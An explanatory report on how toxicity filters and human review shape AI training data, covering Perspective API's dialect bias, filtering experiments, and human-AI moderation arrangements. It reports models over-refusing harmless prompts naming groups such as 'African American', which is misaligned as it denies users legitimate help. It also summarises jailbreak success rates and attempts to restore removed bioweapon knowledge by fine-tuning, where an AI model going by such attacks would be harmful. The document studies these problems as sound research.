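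Jigsaw did not document who the labellers were. Outsiders could show that Perspective flagged African American Language (AAL) too often, but they couldn't find out whether the cause was the labellers, their instructions or the choice of comments.

Jigsaw also retrained its Perspective classifier without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also altered the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity test. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded insults change, but without version numbers nobody could tell whether a model had become less toxic or Perspective had started giving the same text lower scores.

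Developers often used the same tool to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the finished model. If Perspective removes harmless AAL from the training data and is then used to score the model, the score will not show the loss. A model that avoids AAL may even score better. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this makes errors invisible and self-reinforcing. Their argument is logically convincing, but they base it on a review of other research and have not measured how much damage the loop did.

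They also point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw was unusually open about them. It published evidence that its classifier had rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, then ran a public competition to reduce the problem. Competing products may be no better.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites falling demand for a separate tool as a reason and offers users no direct help in moving to another. After that date, nobody outside the company will be able to run the classifier on new text. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can at least compare a replacement with Perspective.

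Replacement classifiers can inherit the same definition. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released. With an LLM judge, each developer can write its own policy, which replaces Jigsaw's definition with the developer's. Results also become hard to compare unless developers publish their policies and keep the old versions.

### Does human review avoid the problem?

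A developer who has people do the filtering still makes many of the same choices, because human review starts with a written policy and a decision about whom to hire.

The people who write the instructions for labelers also influence the labels, even with small changes. In another part of the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, crowdworkers judged whether tweets could offend anyone. With ordinary instructions, they answered "yes" for 42.5% of the AAL tweets. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race. The workers may have understood the tweets better, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

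Human reviewers have an advantage when a rule doesn't fit. A reviewer who sees that the policy prohibits an ordinary sentence in African American Language can tell a manager, while a blocklist keeps removing such sentences until someone checks. A filter also makes the same mistake every time, whereas some of the mistakes reviewers make cancel out, unless the reviewers share a bad policy or a blind spot.

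A filter's assumptions are much easier to measure than a human reviewer's. Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on the same 10.3 million pages and saw whose websites each one removed. A person who spent a minute on each page would need about 172,000 hours to judge them all, and would have to redo much of the work if the policy changed. Even under the same policy, a second review would give somewhat different answers.

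This advantage is worth little if the builders keep the filter secret or don't save old versions. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that recent developers mostly don't release their filters or the filtered data. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, describes the harm filter only as a mixture of rules and classifiers. The developers can still run their own checks, but outsiders have to trust the results.

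Developers can also measure the assumptions in human review, though on a smaller scale. They could ask AAL speakers to write 200 harmless messages in both AAL and mainstream English, then mix them into the reviewers' normal work so that no reviewer sees both versions of a message. If reviewers remove 30 of the AAL versions and 10 of the mainstream English ones, the policy or the team is treating the dialect differently. Reviewing all 400 texts once, at a minute each, takes less than seven hours, and developers can use the same texts to test the filter.

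## What does filtering do to the trained model?

A filter that removes harmless African American Language (AAL) more often than mainstream English leaves the model with less AAL to learn from. Researchers usually measure the damage by the model's *loss*, which shows how badly it predicts a text. The model reads a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Over *n* tokens,

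loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln(probability given to the token that came next).

A lower loss is better. If the loss rises by 0.17, the typical probability of the right token falls by 16%, and if it rises by 0.9, that probability falls by 59%.

Nearly all the experiments concern *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, which uses mostly web text. Feedback comes later and in much smaller amounts, so filtering it may have different effects.

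### Early experiments with web text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. The filters removed every document that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, leaving 85%, 57% and 22% respectively.

The strictest filter made the model much less toxic. Each model continued a set of harmless opening lines, 25 times per opening. Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 44% of the openings with the unfiltered model and 17% with the most strictly filtered one. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

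But the strictly filtered model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic. Loss also rose more for AAL tweets than for tweets in white-aligned English, although the unfiltered model was already worse at AAL. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses.

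Some of this damage may come simply from having 78% fewer documents, but that wouldn't easily explain why the loss rose about five times as much on toxic text, or why it rose more for AAL.

The filtered model's remaining "toxic" output was often harmless. Of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering until the score reached zero would mostly teach the model to avoid that word.

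*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Only one of the four methods it tested changed the training data, by training GPT-2 further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The others steered or selected the model's output. Crowdworkers found the further-trained model no less fluent than the original, but, as with the other methods, it tended to change the subject when an opening was in AAL. The test used only 50 openings in each dialect.

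The paper's most dramatic figures come from steering and provide little evidence about filtering. One steering method raised *perplexity* (*e* to the power of the loss) 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Still, Xu and colleagues trace all these failures to biased toxicity labels, which affect filters too. A model that learns to avoid text labeled "toxic" also learns to avoid AAL and mentions of minorities.

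*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that stricter toxicity filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it, even after further training on labelled examples. The paper compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on differently selected text. The models best at identifying toxicity were trained on data with the least toxic 8% of documents removed.

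Toxicity filters also hurt unrelated abilities. Removing 14% of C4 lowered question-answering scores by 1.2% on average, and removing 39% lowered them by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that having less text may have caused the drop. But a quality filter that removed 9% of the text raised the scores by 2.5%, so it also matters which text is removed. Quality filters also made the models write more toxic text.

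### Keeping some toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of shrinking data by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens from C4, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. They then tried to correct each model's behaviour.

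Their case for keeping toxic text rests on how models store concepts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so concepts have to share them. If a unit vector *v* gives each concept's direction inside the model, a concept's *entanglement* is its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*.

In a tiny test model, patterns that were rare in training were more entangled with other patterns, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction in the model may overlap with the direction for medical vocabulary, for example, so pushing the model away from one would also push it away from the other.

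The researchers used *steering*, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. They also tried preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Training text | Correction | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
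|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

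Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. Weak steering made it much less toxic than that clean model, and it lost almost none of its general ability. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity on Toxigen, but raised its loss enough that the typical probability it assigned to the correct token fell by almost half.

The benefit depends on the correction method. Training the models on example answers barely helped, with Toxigen scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The benefit also shrank when 4chan made up much more than 10% of the text. The best share could differ for larger models, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

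Under strong steering, attacks meant to force harmful answers succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the other. With 200 prompts, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

At least one current developer still deletes some data before training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's pretraining text. It also relied on later training, in which it taught a second model to follow safety principles and then combined that model's abilities with those of the main one.

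### Removing dangerous knowledge

Deletion works much better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to train models that could not help with biological weapons. They removed any pretraining document that contained at least two key terms from a set of 24,453 documents on potentially harmful biology. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored those it judged harmless.

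Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models trained on filtered data withstood this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

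Filtering offers little protection when a chatbot can search the web, because a filtered model could still answer if the prompt included a passage with the answer. The models tested were not chatbots, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about facts.

Abusive language is different because a model needs no rare facts to produce it, only ordinary words such as "stupid" and "filthy" that no filter could remove from the web. By contrast, a particular laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out. O'Brien and colleagues propose this distinction between *knowledge* and *propensity* (a tendency to behave in some way) as a hypothesis. It fits their finding that models trained on text filtered for general harmfulness were not consistently harder to corrupt with further training than unfiltered ones. But the two kinds of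 filtering were tested on different models, so other differences could have contributed.

Another difference is that developers want the model to lack knowledge of weapons, but they want it to recognise a slur, explain why it hurts and avoid using it. That is hard to learn from training data that contains almost no slurs.

Deleting a dangerous recipe from the chat logs used as feedback stops the model from learning it there, but doesn't remove it if the model already learned it in pretraining.

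### What Anthropic's preference labels taught models

The most direct evidence about feedback comes from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022 and Yeh and colleagues later partly relabelled. Paid crowdworkers, rather than ordinary users, gave the feedback. For the "harmless" part, the workers tried to provoke a model into saying something harmful, then compared two of its answers and marked the more harmful one. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. One worker asked about violent crimes, and another asked, "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?"

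Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that the crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were what a developer would want, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. In 44.5% the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the alternative. Each conversation had only one annotator, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the acceptable share is low.

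How much damage this does depends on how the developer uses the labels. A label that ranks one answer as less harmful than another can be true and useful even if both are bad. But a common method, also used by Chehbouni and colleagues, is to first train the model to imitate the preferred answers. The model then learns to write something harmful from nearly half the "harmless" examples.

Researchers trained three versions of each of three older models that had no previous safety training. One version was trained on only the helpful part of the data, one on all the data, and one on everything except conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "gay". The helpful-only versions almost never refused. The table shows how often the other versions refused harmless and unsafe prompts.

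| Model | Harmless prompts, all data | Harmless prompts, identity terms removed | Unsafe prompts, all data | Unsafe prompts, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 34% | 23% | 61% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16% | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26% | 21% | 63% | 59% |

Refusal rates varied with the group named in the prompt. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of harmless prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". In the dataset, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke the model, while "young" and "old" were more common in the helpful part. The models seem to have learned to associate some groups with harmful prompts. Removing the prompts with identity terms reduced refusals of harmless prompts for almost every term,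 which supports this explanation.

But deletion also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, so it isn't a good remedy, and Chehbouni and colleagues intended it as a test rather than an improvement. The refusal figures also slightly overstate how often the models refused, because software identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry". It would count "I'm so sorry I don't understand" as a refusal of a request for a bomb recipe, and this kind of answer became more common after training on the full data.

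A filter could create the same imbalance in user feedback. Suppose 1,000 items mention a group. In 900 of them, users ask ordinary questions. The other 100 are hostile, and the developer has kept them to teach the model to refuse. If a filter wrongly removes half of the ordinary items, the hostile share rises from 10% to 18%. The model is then trained on a more negative picture of the group, even though the developer has added no hostile material.

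The audit can't show how often this happens, because it didn't test any filters for harmful text. Han and colleagues tested a safety filter on real feedback, but they studied refusals, not dialects or groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train any models on their filtered web text and left the effect on behaviour to future work.

Filtering feedback probably harms a model's ability to process a dialect less than filtering pretraining text does, because the model has already been trained on text in the dialect by then. The greater risk is that the model learns less about which answers the dialect's speakers find useful.

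### Alternatives to deletion

Developers have other options for flagged text besides deleting it or training on it normally. The last column of this table shows what each method would probably do with harmless AAL that a filter had wrongly flagged. These entries are inferred from how the methods work, and nobody has measured the effects.

| Treatment of flagged text | What the chatbot learns from it | Likely effect on wrongly flagged AAL |
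|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing | Chatbot sees less AAL |
| Give it less weight | To read and write it, but weakly | Chatbot learns AAL more weakly |
| Mask it | To read it but not to write it | Chatbot understands AAL better than it writes it |
| Label it harmful | To write it and connect it with the label | Chatbot connects AAL with harm |
| Rewrite it | The new version | Chatbot sees mainstream English instead |
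| Train only a separate classifier on it | Nothing | Chatbot sees less AAL, and the classifier learns to flag it |

*Down-weighting* multiplies an item's contribution to the loss by a number between 0 and 1, such as one minus its toxicity score. It seems gentler than deletion unless the scores are badly wrong. Perspective's scores would give "I saw him yesterday" a weight of 0.94 but its AAL equivalent a weight of 0.05, which nearly deletes it. RE-PO down-weights doubtful preference labels, but none of the pretraining experiments above tested partial weights on harmful text.

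*Masking* lets a model read toxic words without training it to produce them. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on text that was about 5% toxic Reddit documents. It kept the sentences that a classifier flagged in the text but set their loss to zero, so the model still had to use them to predict the harmless words that followed.

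The masked model recognised toxic comments better than one trained normally on the same documents, and it wrote significantly less toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement seems to have come from including the toxic ones. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for giving flagged words a high probability. This worked too, but it made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, and the loss would be larger with a classifier that often flags harmless text.

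Masking could suit user feedback well. A developer could let the model read "No, you idiot" in the forum correction but train it only to write the corrected guide.

*Labelling* keeps the harmful text but marks it. Li and colleagues tested a method that puts "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post" before each pretraining text, then starts the model's output with the non-toxic label. Toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on Toxigen but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 2.73.

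In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with other measures in a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a special marker into harmful passages, then had the model avoid words likely to lead to that marker when generating text. They also turned harmful web text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and rewrote some of it with explanations. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss on standard tests, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The markers worked poorly if the model first saw them after pretraining, because even ordinary further training could undo their effect. Since feedback also arrives after pretraining, labelling it may be equally fragile.

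*Rewriting* can change the facts. In one example from Maini and colleagues, an LLM turned a web page describing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and child. The published excerpt of the conversation explains that lynching was racist, but leaves out the place and date and adds trees that the original doesn't mention. An LLM rewriting a rude user's correction of a date could lose the date in the same way.

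The last option is to keep harmful text out of the chatbot and use it only to train a separate classifier. The chatbot doesn't learn to write the abuse, and the developer still has a way to recognise it. However, the classifier shouldn't be built on a heavily filtered model. When Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on their strictly filtered model, its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the detection results later in training.

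Researchers tested these alternatives on pretraining text, so a developer would have to test whether they work on feedback. It could train the same chatbot three times, with all its feedback, with flagged items deleted, and with flagged items masked. It could then send each version the 200 paired messages for testing reviewers and have AAL speakers compare the answers without knowing which version produced them.

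## How can people and classifiers divide the work?

A developer can have people check the items a filter flags before deleting or masking them. In the million-item example, the filter flags 67,000 items. If three reviewers each spend a minute on every flagged item, the work takes 3,350 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for reviewing all million items.

Most of the flagged items are harmless, so having people check them helps a lot. If the reviewers had the same error rates as before, made mistakes independently and decided by majority, they would restore about 48,600 of the 49,000 false removals and wrongly restore about 500 of the 18,000 harmful items. Precision would rise from 27% to 98%, while recall would fall from 90% to about 87%. The 2,000 harmful items the filter missed would stay in the data, because nobody reviews the items it passes.

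Reviewers won't restore many harmless items if they misread the same texts that the filter misclassifies. In the earlier example, a minority dialect made up 5% of all items, and the filter wrongly removed 15% of its harmless ones. The dialect would make up about 12% of the flagged items. Having three people who know the dialect read its 8,250 flagged items would take about 410 hours.

### Five arrangements at Google

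Having people check flagged items is only one way to share the work. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of combining an LLM with the reviewers who enforce Google's rules. The study covered platform moderation rather than training feedback, and it used PaLM 2, a model from 2023.

The first four arrangements were tested on 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged. The comments covered four policies (hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation), with equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments for each. The fifth arrangement was tested on a working review queue.

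| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| LLM passes clearly harmless items, people judge the rest | 85–99% of harmless comments skipped review, while 95% of harmful ones still reached people |
| LLM removes clearly harmful items, people judge the rest | LLM removed 49–99.7% of harmful comments at 95% precision |
| LLM judges everything | It matched the reviewers' verdicts on 90–98% of comments |
| LLM checks people's verdicts | It disagreed with 7.4% of them |
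| LLM highlights suspicious words for reviewers | Reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11 |

Automatic removal would be much less precise on training feedback, because harmful items are rarer there than in these test sets, where they make up half the items. If 2% of the feedback were harmful, precision would fall from 95% to about 28%.

Passing clearly harmless items is less sensitive to the base rate. This table applies Google's hate speech results to the million-item example, again with three reviewers per item.

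| Filter | Items for people | Hours | Harmful items nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, 90% recall | 67,000 | 3,350 | 2,000 |
| Google's LLM, 95.5% recall | 150,000 | 7,500 | 900 |
| Google's LLM, 99.1% recall | 264,000 | 13,200 | 180 |
| None | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

Many of Google's harmless comments were offensive without quite breaking a rule, so ordinary feedback may be easier to recognize as harmless. But the LLM did worse in a trial on a real queue of user reports, about 90% of which were mistaken. When set to catch 95.1% of the harmful items, it would have spared people from reviewing 41.5% of the queue, including about 46% of the harmless items. Thomas and colleagues had put more than 20 policies into one prompt and simplified them to catch more harm, which probably explains much of the drop.

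The LLM's disagreements with reviewers were a useful sign that a label needed rechecking, but they didn't show who was right. When the researchers judged 400 disputed comments, they agreed with the LLM on 34–49%, depending on the policy, and with the original reviewers on 43–52%. The rest needed context that the researchers lacked. A developer could send disputed items to a third person fairly cheaply, though this won't catch mistakes that the LLM and the reviewer both make.

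The gains from highlighting are promising but uncertain, and reviewers did not get faster. Thomas and colleagues studied reviewers who had chosen to use the feature and compared their work with what they had done in the previous two weeks, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Auditing the items that the filter passed

To estimate how many harmful items remain, a developer has to check a sample of the items the filter passed. In the million-item example, 2,000 of the 933,000 passed items are harmful, or about 0.21%. A random sample of 10,000 passed items would include about 21 harmful ones. Finding 21 would suggest that the 933,000 include between 1,200 and 3,000 harmful items.

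Reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the real misses. With the error rates above, a majority of three would wrongly call about 72 harmless items harmful, so the developer would count about 93 misses instead of 21. The developer therefore needs to check those 93 items again more carefully, which is a small job.

Comparing dialects takes a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

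*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

items in each dialect.

| Comparison | Error rates | Items needed in each dialect |
|---|---|---|
| False removals among harmless items | 15% and 4.5% | 120 |
| False removals among harmless items | 7.5% and 5% | 1,470 |
| Misses among passed items | 1% and 0.2% | 1,460 |
| Misses among passed items | 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 |

The sample used to measure false removals has to be drawn from all the feedback before filtering. A sample of only removed items leaves out the harmless items the filter kept, so it can't be used to calculate what share of harmless items the filter removes.

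A random audit of 10,000 passed items would include about 450 in the minority dialect, with perhaps one or two misses among them. Getting 11,700 minority-dialect items by random sampling would mean auditing about 260,000 items. If the developer can identify the dialect, it can draw 11,700 items from each group instead, which would take three reviewers about 1,170 hours. An unreliable dialect detector would make the comparison unreliable at any sample size.

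### Sending uncertain items to people

A developer can also use the filter's scores to choose what people review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) supports this for tweets, finding that scores ranked them well enough to direct reviewers to the ones most likely to break the rules. Full automation, however, would either remove a lot of harmless text or miss a lot of hate speech in every language tested. On average, 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets were offensive but not hateful.

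The more common plan is to let software handle the items it classifies with high confidence and give people the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of its judgments that agreed. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human reviewers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the reviewers were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the reviewers' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

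By these figures, the AI misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident about 125 of them. When Jain and colleagues gave reviewers the AI's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. About 167 errors remained, three-quarters of them in sentences that reviewers never saw because the AI was confident.

Routing also fails if the software's confidence predicts its errors poorly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets, including tests of deception, bias and cultural knowledge. On 12.7% of the items, a panel of three people was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. A perfect router would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

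The real routers achieved almost none of this. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and reviewing condition, the best routing rule for each did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the people alone or the model alone, whichever was better. Shi and colleagues had chosen tasks that were hard for models, and fitted their rules to several kinds of task at once. Jain and colleagues' system did one job and had fairly accurate confidence scores, which may be why it succeeded. Filtering feedback involves many kinds of judgement, from spotting slurs to checking dates, so a developer should test routing separately on each.

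Disagreement between automated decisions can be more useful than a single score for choosing which items people should review. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) studies messages that mix languages, and uses such disagreement as a simple reason to send an item to a person. But several models may all misclassify messages in a dialect with high confidence, so a developer still needs to send people a random sample of high-confidence items.

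### When reviewers see the machine's verdict

Even the items that reach people may not get an independent judgement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions, mostly about health and vaccination. In the main experiment, when reviewers worked without help, a majority of five reviewers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other reviewers saw those labels as suggestions, the figure rose to 81–87%. The reviewers who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

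Showing reviewers a filter's suggestions can make the filter look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against reviewers' labels, and its F1 was 0.47 when the reviewers had worked alone but 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. Agreement among reviewers can also be misleading. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five reviewers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to as much as 38% with them. The labels were subjective, so the reviewers may sometimes have been right to change their minds. Even so, a developer can't use labels influenced by a filter as independent evidence that the filter works.

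Shi and colleagues used tasks with known answers, which makes the harm easier to see. When reviewers saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason, their panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet had got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it had got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, which hid the drop on the items where human correction mattered most. The study did not randomly assign reviewers to see Sonnet's answers, so other differences between the two conditions may have contributed.

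Extra work can also discourage corrections. In a randomised experiment for *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an "AI" had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. People who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a wrong one rejected fewer wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Requiring reviewers to justify restoring an item, but not confirming its removal, could similarly make them more likely to agree with the filter.

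Participants in that experiment caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written rules. This is worrying because feedback review depends heavily on applying rules, though the experiment's subject, emissions accounting, is less familiar to people than insults are. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and notes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

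Suggestions can also reduce people's own biases. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 participants judged disputes between parties with unequal power. Suggestions labelled as coming from AI weakened four biases and removed another, but strengthened one and introduced a new one. The suggestions were unusually good because the researchers had prepared them from real moderators' judgements.

In the million-item example, suppose that seeing the filter's verdict makes each reviewer confirm 20% of its false removals instead of 5%. A majority of three would then exclude about 5,100 harmless items instead of 355. Even if the score is hidden, reviewers who know that every item in their queue was flagged have a strong hint. To prevent this, the developer could mix the 10,000 audit items into the same queue without identifying them.

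Developers can still give reviewers evidence without a verdict. For a disputed date, that could be a reliable source rather than a note saying that the user is probably wrong. Jain and colleagues found that search results and quotations improved reviewers' accuracy when the AI was right (from 71.3% to 79.3%) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. But once the reviewers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made them less accurate than no help at all. A developer should therefore repeat such tests as its reviewers gain experience.

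### Retraining the filter on corrected labels

Developers can use reviewers' decisions to improve the filter, but which items people review limits what it can learn. If people check only the flagged items, the new training labels will identify many of the filter's false removals but none of its misses. If the developer also treats every passed item as harmless, the 2,000 misses become wrong examples that train the filter to keep missing the same kinds of abuse.

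*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows a related effect in an image classifier. The researchers began with 50,000 pictures that included too many dogs, then repeatedly added 5,000 new examples and retrained the classifier. The larger the share of examples that the classifier had labelled itself, the more its bias towards dogs grew. The mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, so it would apply to dialects too. Human corrections that merely repeat the filter's verdict would act like machine labels.

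Random audits help here as well, because they supply examples that the filter didn't select. OpenAI's moderation team similarly had people label random prompts along with high-scoring and uncertain ones. A developer should also set aside some items that reviewers judged without seeing any automated output, and use them only for testing.

According to Meta's published accounts of its AI characters and of BlenderBot 3, software filtered most of the user feedback, and paid reviewers judged a manageable sample.

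### Soft labels

All these arrangements end with a single verdict, which hides disagreement among reviewers. If two of five reviewers find an item harmful, a majority vote records it as harmless. A *soft label* records 0.4 instead. A classifier that gives the item a probability *q* of being harmful then has a loss of

−[0.4 ln *q* + 0.6 ln(1 − *q*)],

which is lowest when *q* is 0.4. The classifier therefore learns to predict the share of people who would object, and the developer can decide separately what share justifies removal. With a threshold of 0.35, for example, it would remove this item.

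Counting votes gives careless and careful reviewers equal weight. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead train a second model to decide how much weight each reviewer's label should get on each text. They alternate between training the toxicity classifier on the weighted labels and adjusting the weights to improve its results on whichever group of texts it handles worst. This requires a small set of texts with trusted labels, about 1,000 in their main tests.

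The method is meant to stop the classifier from relying on misleading phrases. For example, an answer that explains how to reach the dark web might look harmless because it includes the words "I must remind you that". Cheng and colleagues report that the method has better average and worst-group accuracy than simple vote counts. But they aim to find one correct label, so the method may give little weight to a minority who disagree with the trusted labels. A developer that wants to preserve honest disagreement would do better with the plain vote share.

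But the vote share doesn't show who objected. If two of ten reviewers belong to the group an item insults and only those two object, the soft label is 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if any two reviewers objected because they misread a joke.

### Jury learning

*Jury learning* keeps track of who objected. For *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their software works in four steps:

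1. It learns to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts whether a viewer will like a film.
2. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, or 12 people with a certain mix of races and political views.
3. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. The median of those averages becomes the verdict.

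The developer can also change the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women. This is much cheaper than hiring a new panel, but no juror reads the new comment, so the verdict depends on how well the software predicts their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. A version that used people's groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using individual histories.

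Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the original reviewers' share of non-white members, and changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The changes tended to involve comments people disagreed about.

That figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a jury. The jury software predicted the average rating of the original reviewers better than the ordinary classifier did, so some decisions would have changed even with the same mix of people. The study also didn't test whether the new decisions were better, a test that would first require agreement on whose opinion should count.

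### Who chooses the jury?

With jury learning, whoever builds the filter decides whose opinions count. The builder of an ordinary classifier makes much the same choice, perhaps without noticing. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) calls the people who labelled such a classifier's training data an "implicit jury", because builders often inherit them with a ready-made dataset. With soft labels, builders make a similar choice when they set the threshold for removal. Removing anything that 20% of reviewers find harmful lets small groups veto feedback, including groups that object to any mention of gay people.

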